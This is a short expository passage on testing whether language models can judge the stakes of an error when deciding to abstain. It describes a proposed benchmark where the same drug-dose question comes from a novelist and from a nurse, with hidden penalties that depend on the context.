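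The hardest ability to test is judging the stakes. A model that abstains more when told that errors lose nine points is following an instruction, whereas a careful doctor or engineer can tell from the situation how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues suggest that questions without a stated scoring rule could test this ability if the scoring depended on the context. For example, a benchmark could include the same drug-dose question from a novelist and from a nurse about to give an injection, with a hidden penalty for a wrong answer of 1 for the novelist and 99 for the nurse. A model that understood the stakes would abstain more often for the nurse. The designers would have to decide how much worse an error is in the nurse's case, and experts may disagree.
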